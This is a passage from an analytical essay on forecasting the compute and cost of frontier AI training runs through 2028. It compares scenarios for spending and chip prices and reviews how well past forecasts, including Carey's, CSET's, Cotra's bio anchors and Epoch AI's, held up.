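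Forecasts of reinforcement learning cover much smaller increases in compute than forecasts of pre-training loss. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that most runs end long before scores approach a ceiling, and that several teams replace the curve that levels off with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. Both fitted the data almost perfectly. Their extrapolations were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics and varied more in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues also extrapolated their main curve by a factor of two, whereas pre-training forecasts have stayed accurate when extrapolated by factors of 100 to 300. Their largest run was also less than a thousandth the size of the billion-dollar run and trained mostly on mathematics, so it is weak evidence of how far a frontier developer could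 get with harder and more varied problems.

### Longer reasoning and its recurring cost

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to make good use of longer reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that most of the improvement in reasoning models came from this extra length, and little from better thinking at a given length. In one comparison, training raised a model's score somewhat at the same reasoning length, but letting the model write about 30 times as many tokens raised it much more.

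Ord supported this with the charts that OpenAI published for o1. On a school mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. By his estimate, a developer needs about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. He concluded that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over. Raising reinforcement learning compute from 1 to 10 percent of pre-training compute adds only 9 percent to the cost of training a model. Once it equals pre-training compute, another tenfold increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive.

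The difference matters because a developer pays for training once and for reasoning every time someone uses the model. The model from the billion-dollar run has 2 trillion parameters and performs 4 × 10¹² operations per token. At the run's price for compute, a 1,000-token answer costs about 0.8 cents and a 30,000-token answer costs 24 cents. Ord equates a 1,000-fold increase in inference with a 100-fold increase in training, so reasoning for 30 times as many tokens gives about the same gain as using ten times the training compute. The developer could get a similar gain by spending another $9 billion on training, which would produce a model about three times as large whose 1,000-token answers would cost 2.5 cents each.

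On these numbers, the larger training run pays for itself after about 42 billion answers. A billion people asking one question a day would reach that number in six weeks. In practice, most questions don't need 30,000 tokens of reasoning, so the developer can pay for long reasoning only on the hard ones. It can also offer longer reasoning immediately, without first obtaining $9 billion and the chips for a larger training run.

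Parts of Ord's argument have good replies. A model without the training cannot benefit as much from 30 times as many tokens, so the gain comes from both the training and the longer reasoning. His rates also come from a few charts that cover one kind of mathematics problem and lack numbers on one axis, and Khatri and colleagues found that returns vary greatly with the method and the size of the model. Some readers also disputed his premise that pre-training had stalled.

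Newer models can score higher without running longer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 72.6 percent on a test of computer use at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* found that the model used 54 million tokens on a set of benchmarks, fewer than the median of 65 million for comparable models. But it cost $6.24 per task, so Ord's point about recurring costs still applies even if reasoning has become more efficient.

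The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of how much reasoning has added. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The 8-point difference includes more than the effect of longer answers, because reasoning models also get more reinforcement learning and most of their developers' attention. Better data and methods helped models without reasoning too, so their 6 points a year can't be attributed to compute alone. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning as a gain as large as the transformer on some benchmarks. If it was a one-time gain, part of the 14 points a year will not continue.

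### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Two OpenAI models from 2025 show that judging models by training compute can be misleading. GPT-4.5, released in February, used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, quotes an OpenAI engineer as saying that no single cluster was large enough for it. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the prices of GPT-4o. Many people found the model disappointing, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts, and some took it as proof that larger training runs no longer brought worthwhile improvements.

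GPT-4.5 improved about as much as expected from its compute. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates the normal effect of compute from eight Llama 3 models, which used similar methods because Meta released them within eight months of one another. GPT-4.5's benchmark scores were on or above that trend. But developers had also found cheaper ways to get the same gain.

GPT-5 followed in August and did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Reasoning methods had made it possible to cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. As an illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning training could match one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million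 of older post-training methods.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, experimental compute and practice problems to do so while competing with Anthropic. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The comparison between the two models is therefore good evidence that a smaller final training run can produce a better model, but not that a company can make progress with less compute overall.

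GPT-5 was not a unique case. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant 56 times as much. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is consistent with this. The fivefold trend tracks the largest training runs, which often have not produced the best models.

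Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Training after the pre-training stage had typically used about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and by one estimate developers could increase it tenfold every four months. At that pace it would match pre-training after eight months, and further increases would then noticeably raise the cost of the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with a score of 166, but outsiders can't test the prediction because they have no reliable figure for its training compute.

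### Small models and the falling price of a fixed capability

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that small models increasingly beat much larger ones, so size and compute are becoming poor guides to ability. If she is right, a given level of ability should keep getting cheaper, because smaller models cost less to run.

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen very quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks on different models between April 2024 and late 2025. This method counts the extra tokens that reasoning models write, which a comparison of prices per token would miss. For the models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, from September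 2026, estimates that it fell by a factor of 13 each year.

Better methods account for only part of this, because chips also improved and companies cut their profit margins as competition grew. To remove these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which sell close to cost because any company can host them, and divided the fall in their prices by the fall in hardware prices. That left a gain of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with the 2024 estimate of about threefold and a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the price study measures the cost of running models and the 2024 study measures the compute needed to train them. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, which may not save any training compute.

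How fast prices fell also varied widely with the level of ability. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, the data were too sparse to establish any improvement.

Hooker's claim holds up well when comparing new small models with old large ones. The best models that fit on a personal computer trail the frontier by less than a year, according to Epoch AI. But this does not show that compute has stopped mattering. gpt-oss-20b beats GPT-3 with about a ninth of the parameters, yet took about the same compute to train. Developers also often train small models on the output of large ones, so small models are cheap partly because someone already paid for a larger run. And among models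 of the same generation, the larger one usually still performs better, as in the reinforcement learning experiments, where the bigger model needed a sixth of the compute.

Prices at the frontier support this reading. The cost of achieving a fixed score fell sharply, but the cost of running GPQA-Diamond on newly released models rose, and the cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly flat, with some models costing thousands of dollars. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this to demand for better models, which are larger and reason for longer. Last year's level of ability is now available for perhaps a tenth of the price, but using the best available model costs as much as before, or more.

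## Running the whole forecast and comparing it with past forecasts

In December 2026, $1 billion buys about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at $2.50 per H100-hour and 35 percent utilisation. To project the run two years ahead, a forecaster needs one growth rate for the budget and another for the computing each dollar buys. Every later step depends on those two rates and some further choices.

### Three cases for the end of 2028

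In the first case, trends continue. The budget grows 3.5 times a year and the compute per dollar 1.49 times, which are Epoch AI's current figures, so the run reaches

5 × 10²⁶ × 3.5² × 1.49² ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP

In the second, spending growth halves, meaning the budget takes twice as long to double. It grows 1.87 times (√3.5) a year and reaches $3.5 billion. (Halving the percentage increase instead, from 250 to 125 percent a year, would give $5.1 billion.) In the third, chip rents stay flat. The budget still grows 3.5 times a year, but a dollar buys no more computing in 2028 than it did in 2026. This is a reasonable case to test after a year in which H100 rents rose while new chips kept improving.

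| Step | Trends continue | Spending growth halves | Rents stay flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $12.3 billion | $3.5 billion | $12.3 billion |
| FLOP, in units of 10²⁷ | 14 (8 to 26) | 3.9 (2.3 to 7.3) | 6.1 (4.4 to 9.3) |
| Parameters, in trillions | 10.6 (2.6 to 33) | 5.7 (1.4 to 17) | 7.1 (1.9 to 20) |
| Tokens, in trillions | 213 (74 to 920) | 114 (40 to 490) | 143 (54 to 560) |
| Loss, original Chinchilla fit | 1.745 (1.740 to 1.749) | 1.756 (1.750 to 1.762) | 1.752 (1.748 to 1.755) |
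| Loss, corrected fit | 1.843 (1.841 to 1.846) | 1.850 (1.846 to 1.853) | 1.847 (1.845 to 1.849) |

The central figures assume 20 tokens per parameter. The FLOP ranges allow for a starting rent of $2.35 to $2.95, utilisation of 30 to 50 percent and, where chips improve, price-performance growth of 36 to 66 percent a year. The ranges for parameters and tokens also allow for 4 to 200 tokens per parameter. Each range combines all the unfavourable values at one end and all the favourable ones at the other, so the true value is more likely to be near the middle than at either end.

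In the first case, finishing the training run in 100 days would take the equivalent of 4.5 million H100s at one site, and finishing in six months would take 2.5 million. The largest known data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI, and Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* says that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The run is therefore possible at one very large site if the developer can devote most of the site's hardware to training for six months.

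The supply of text is a tighter limit. An ordinary model would need 213 trillion tokens, which is within the estimated stock of 300 trillion, but a sparse model trained on 120 tokens per parameter would need about 520 trillion. The loss formula assumes fresh text, so the first column is too optimistic for a sparse model unless synthetic or repeated text works about as well.

### Which input matters most

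The next table starts from the first case and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low value | High value | Effect on FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of spending per year | 1.87 times | 3.5 times | 3.5 times |
| Growth of compute per dollar per year | none | 1.49 times | 2.2 times |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% | 1.7 times |
| Rent per H100-hour at the start | $2.95 | $2.35 | 1.3 times |

Spending matters most, and its lead grows with the length of the forecast because the gap in growth rates compounds while a mistake about utilisation does not. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar view for 2030. It put the uncertainty in chips and run length at a factor of 3 to 10, and in investment at about 300. (Its own scenarios for the largest cluster in 2030, from $30 billion to $1 trillion, differ by a factor of only 33, but even that is more than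 the other two.)

The starting point can matter more than any of these. If the largest runs have grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, they now use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the same growth rates lead to 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2028, eight times the figure in the first column. Nobody outside the leading companies can say which starting point is closer to the largest run under way today.

Spending growth matters less further along the chain. Moving the number of tokens per parameter from one end of its range to the other changes a model's size by a factor of seven, while halving spending growth changes it by less than a factor of two. Switching between the two Chinchilla fits changes the loss about nine times as much as halving spending growth does. The two fits give closer results for the reducible part of the loss, which falls by 26 to 39 percent under the original fit and 31 to 44 percent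 under the corrected one.

### Where the calculation has to stop

The forecast has to stop at loss, because no reliable formula turns a loss of 1.745 or 1.756 into a benchmark score, a time horizon or a list of tasks. One shortcut, extending the Epoch Capabilities Index at 14 points a year, can't show what a cut in spending would do. It adds 28 points by the end of 2028 in all three cases, because the trend is measured against time, not compute.

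The other approach is to multiply compute by a rate of algorithmic progress and compare the product with past models. Published rates run from 1.57 to 10 times a year, so the multiplier over two years could be anything from 2.5 to 100. That range is far wider than any in the tables, and the forecast would depend mostly on which multiplier was chosen.

### What people expected in 2018

In 2018, OpenAI reported that the largest training runs were doubling in size every few months, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a congressional committee that the company expected this to continue for another five years. Carey calculated what that would cost, starting from AlphaGo Zero, which cost about $10 million including preliminary experiments. Because compute was growing tenfold a year while its price was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, the cost of the largest project would rise tenfold every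 1.1 to 1.4 years.

Carey then set two ceilings on spending. A large technology company might spend its whole research budget of about $20 billion on one project, and the US government might spend $200 billion, or 1 percent of national output, the same share it spent on the Manhattan Project. The trend would hit the first ceiling in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years and the second in 5 to 6. Chips a thousand times cheaper than expected would add 3 or 4 years. Carey presented these times as upper bounds and said the trend might end sooner.

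The old pace ended much sooner. Had it continued, the largest run would have reached about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by March 2023. GPT-4, released that month, took about 2 × 10²⁵, 3,000 times less. GPT-3 was already about 200 times below the old trend in 2020. So Carey's bound held and Brockman's forecast failed. But these results don't test the ceilings, because the largest run with a published cost estimate, Grok 4, cost about $500 million, a fortieth of $20 billion. Developers stopped increasing their budgets that fast long before they ran out of money, then settled into a slower trend that has lasted for years.

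*On AI and Compute*, the 2019 post that summarised the exchange, also estimated the computation in 18 years of human thought at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP and predicted a project of that size within five years, even if growth slowed. GPT-4 exceeded that amount a year early. The comparison with a brain added little, because the estimates Carey collected for simulating one ranged from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second, a factor of about 300 billion. Almost any training run could count as brain-sized under one of them.

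In a reply published by AI Impacts, Garfinkel warned against reading OpenAI's data as evidence that dramatically more capable systems were coming soon. He pointed to drug development, where research spending had grown exponentially while the flow of new drugs stayed steady. His warning was reasonable on the evidence of 2018, but more compute improved AI systems more than he feared. GPT-3 and GPT-4 followed within five years, after far less growth in compute than OpenAI's trend implied.

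### CSET and the slowdown

In 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) repeated Carey's exercise with newer data. If the old trend continued and computing got no cheaper, a single model would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the date moved only to May 2027. Chips would run short even earlier, because by December 2025 one model would need every accelerator in every cloud data centre for three years. CSET concluded that the trend would probably break soon, or perhaps already had, and that future progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute.

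The first half was right, but the second was wrong about compute. Epoch AI finds that the compute trend among the five largest language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. CSET had proved that one growth rate was impossible, but its argument didn't rule out any slower rate, including fivefold a year. It expected growth to slow rather than stop, but underestimated how much growth would remain.

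CSET's figures for GPT-4, made before the model appeared, show how one link in the chain can hold while the next breaks. CSET assumed a model 100 times the size of GPT-3, or 17.5 trillion parameters, and used OpenAI's 2020 formulas to calculate that it would need at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute figure was within a factor of two of Epoch AI's later estimate, but the parameter count was about ten times Erdil's estimate. CSET's figures were an illustration, not a prediction, so the match in compute was partly luck. Even starting from the right amount of compute, though, the 2020 formulas would have given a model far too large.

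A later CSET paper estimated that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of programming problems a model solved from about 65 to 75 percent, and that $1 billion would raise it to only about 80 percent and $1 trillion to 90. The paper noted that record scores already exceeded those numbers because people had found better ways to use existing models. Its estimates were therefore out of date on publication as a forecast of what AI could do, though they may have been a fair measure of what compute alone would add. The paper also reported signs that growth in the compute used for the largest training runs was slowing. Compute rose 22-fold in the 23 months between GPT-4 and xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, or fivefold a year.

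### The biological anchors report

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra forecast when AI would match the full range of human abilities. Her report estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using biological comparisons that ranged from a human brain to all of animal evolution, and then estimated when developers could afford that much. Her central estimate was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from February 2026, judges that estimate about twenty years too late. This judgment is based on current forecasts, since AI has not yet reached that level.

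The review attributes most of the error to one input, the rate at which better methods make compute more productive. Cotra assumed about 30 percent a year, but the measured rate was about 200 percent. Over five years, 30 percent compounds to a factor of 3.7 and 200 percent to a factor of 243. Her main source was a study of image recognition in which the best system of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy. That is a gain of nearly 70 percent a year, which Cotra lowered because she expected slower progress on a broad, poorly defined goal than on a narrow benchmark. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any of the other three.

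It is less clear than the review suggests how much of the forecast error came from algorithmic progress. The review's numbers come from *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (Crox, 2025), which checks a later model that Tom Davidson built on Cotra's. Crox found that effective compute had grown about 12 times a year, while the model expected 2.5. (The review gives the expected figure as 3.6, but it also gives 3.6 as the measured growth of compute alone, so one of the two is probably a slip.) If algorithmic progress contributed a factor of 3 a year instead of the expected 1.3, it accounts for about half of that gap on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from more money, longer training runs and better chips. The review calls the spending forecast nearly right, which fits Epoch AI's older estimate of spending growth, 2.4 times a year, better than its current estimate of 3.5. And if the true rate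 of algorithmic progress is closer to the lowest recent estimate, 1.57 times a year, than to 3, the forecast of 30 percent a year was not far off.

Correcting the inputs moves the forecast only part of the way to 2030. In Crox's version of Davidson's model, faster growth in compute and methods moves full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from a judgement that AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, which Crox admits is hard to support with data. With that assumption, the model predicts late 2028, or about 2030 on average once Crox allows for uncertainty and slower growth. So even the corrected forecast depends on a conversion from compute to ability that nobody has measured.

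Critics disagree about whether better inputs could have fixed the method. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that longer reasoning changed how training compute relates to ability, the sort of surprise Yudkowsky had predicted would upset Cotra's calculation. The review treats that change as too small to matter across twelve powers of ten. A commenter on the reply sides with Cotra, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

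The same reply shows how errors combine in an estimate with many steps. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of four or five. If all five err the same way, it is off by a factor of 32. The review says Cotra's errors did share a direction. A reader suggested to Astral Codex Ten that this was because social pressure favoured a respectable date, and that other inputs would have shifted to preserve it. The review's author answered that only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, which left little room to choose. The reader replied that Cotra later shortened her forecast by making about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Neither side can prove its case, but the dispute is a reason to check which way a forecaster rounded.

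### Epoch AI's projections to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from August 2024, estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. These estimates describe what was technically possible, not what was likely to happen.

| Constraint | Largest possible run, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
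| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last row reflects the minimum time that a model's sequential training steps take, however many chips share the work. Epoch AI concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, which would require training compute to grow about fourfold a year. Its power estimate started from a Llama 3.1 model that needed 27 megawatts. A run 5,000 times larger would need only about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts, because chips would become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double that efficiency, and runs would last three times as long.

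After two years, the study has held up where it can be checked. Fourfold growth from that Llama model gives 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, and Grok 4 reached three times that. The study expected campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and Epoch AI already lists one of about 1.1 gigawatts. But a claim that a run is feasible is hard to disprove, because if the run never happens, developers may just have chosen not to pay for it. Extending the trends-continue case to the end of 2030 gives a run of 3.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP that costs $150 billion.

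Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* projected that the top models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 if growth continued at fourfold a year. The first model in its data to do so was Grok-3, two months into 2025. Epoch AI's 2025 study of thresholds predicted that 10 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 were 10 and 80 models.

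The counts are much harder to check. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives estimates above 10²⁶ for only two models, but the list ends in mid-2025. The estimate for one of them, Claude Opus 4, is a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶, with a range that starts at 5 × 10²⁵. Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which suggests that the median projection for 2027 may be too high.

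If so, the link that failed is the share of compute that goes to one run. OpenAI had enough chips for a larger run but found better uses for them. Had GPT-5 followed the old pattern of hundredfold increases in compute between generations, it would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training. According to Transformer, that would probably have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which an Epoch AI researcher called "pretty irresponsible".

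Epoch AI tested its counting method on the past, and the predictions were off by an average of 5 models after two years and 8.5 after five. The test did not cover the step from money to compute, because it extended the trend in training compute directly, while the real projection derived compute from investment and chip prices. In building the scenarios, Epoch AI also ran a check that other forecasters could copy. It added up the electricity that all its projected runs would use in 2030, found the total implausible, and cut its median figure for the largest cluster from $300 billion to $200 billion.

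### Inputs have been easier to forecast than results

Forecasts of compute have been more accurate than forecasts of what AI models can do. The 2019 prediction of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, Epoch AI's predicted date for a 10²⁶ FLOP run and AI 2027's projection of the world's chip capacity were all close. The compute forecasts that failed badly either extended a very fast trend for five years or assumed that rapid growth would stop when that trend ended. The ability forecasts from Garfinkel, CSET and Cotra all tended to underestimate progress, and in each case compute or better methods contributed more than the forecaster had allowed for.

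The comparison is not quite fair. Most of the successful input forecasts looked one to five years ahead, when part of the outcome was already visible in construction sites and chip orders, while Cotra looked thirty years ahead. Inputs are also easier to score, although many of Epoch AI's compute estimates are rough, so a forecast can look accurate partly because the true figure is uncertain.

People also still discuss these forecasts because they were bold, influential or instructively wrong. Nobody has gone back to score the many that attracted no attention, which include wild forecasts as well as dull ones that turned out right. The surviving examples come from a small circle of researchers who read and advised one another, which makes shared mistakes likely, and Epoch AI supplies most of the outcome data as well as several of the forecasts. The pattern of results arriving sooner than expected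 is suggestive, but half a dozen famous cases cannot establish the size or direction of the next error.

### Checks for reading a forecast

- Find the starting run, and see whether its compute was published or estimated. An eightfold difference at the start is still there at the end.
- Separate the growth of spending from the growth of compute per dollar, then redo the sum with spending growing half as fast.
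- Ask whether the forecaster says a run could happen or that someone will pay for it.
- Look for a multiplier for better methods. Check where the rate came from and whether the scaling law already includes part of the gain.
- Find the step where compute or loss turns into ability, and ask what data supports it. If there is none, treat everything after that step as judgement.
- See whether each input has a range, and whether the forecaster rounded them all in the same direction.
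- Add up the chips, power and text the forecast needs, and compare them with what companies are building.
- Write down what published figure, by what date, would show the forecast to be wrong.
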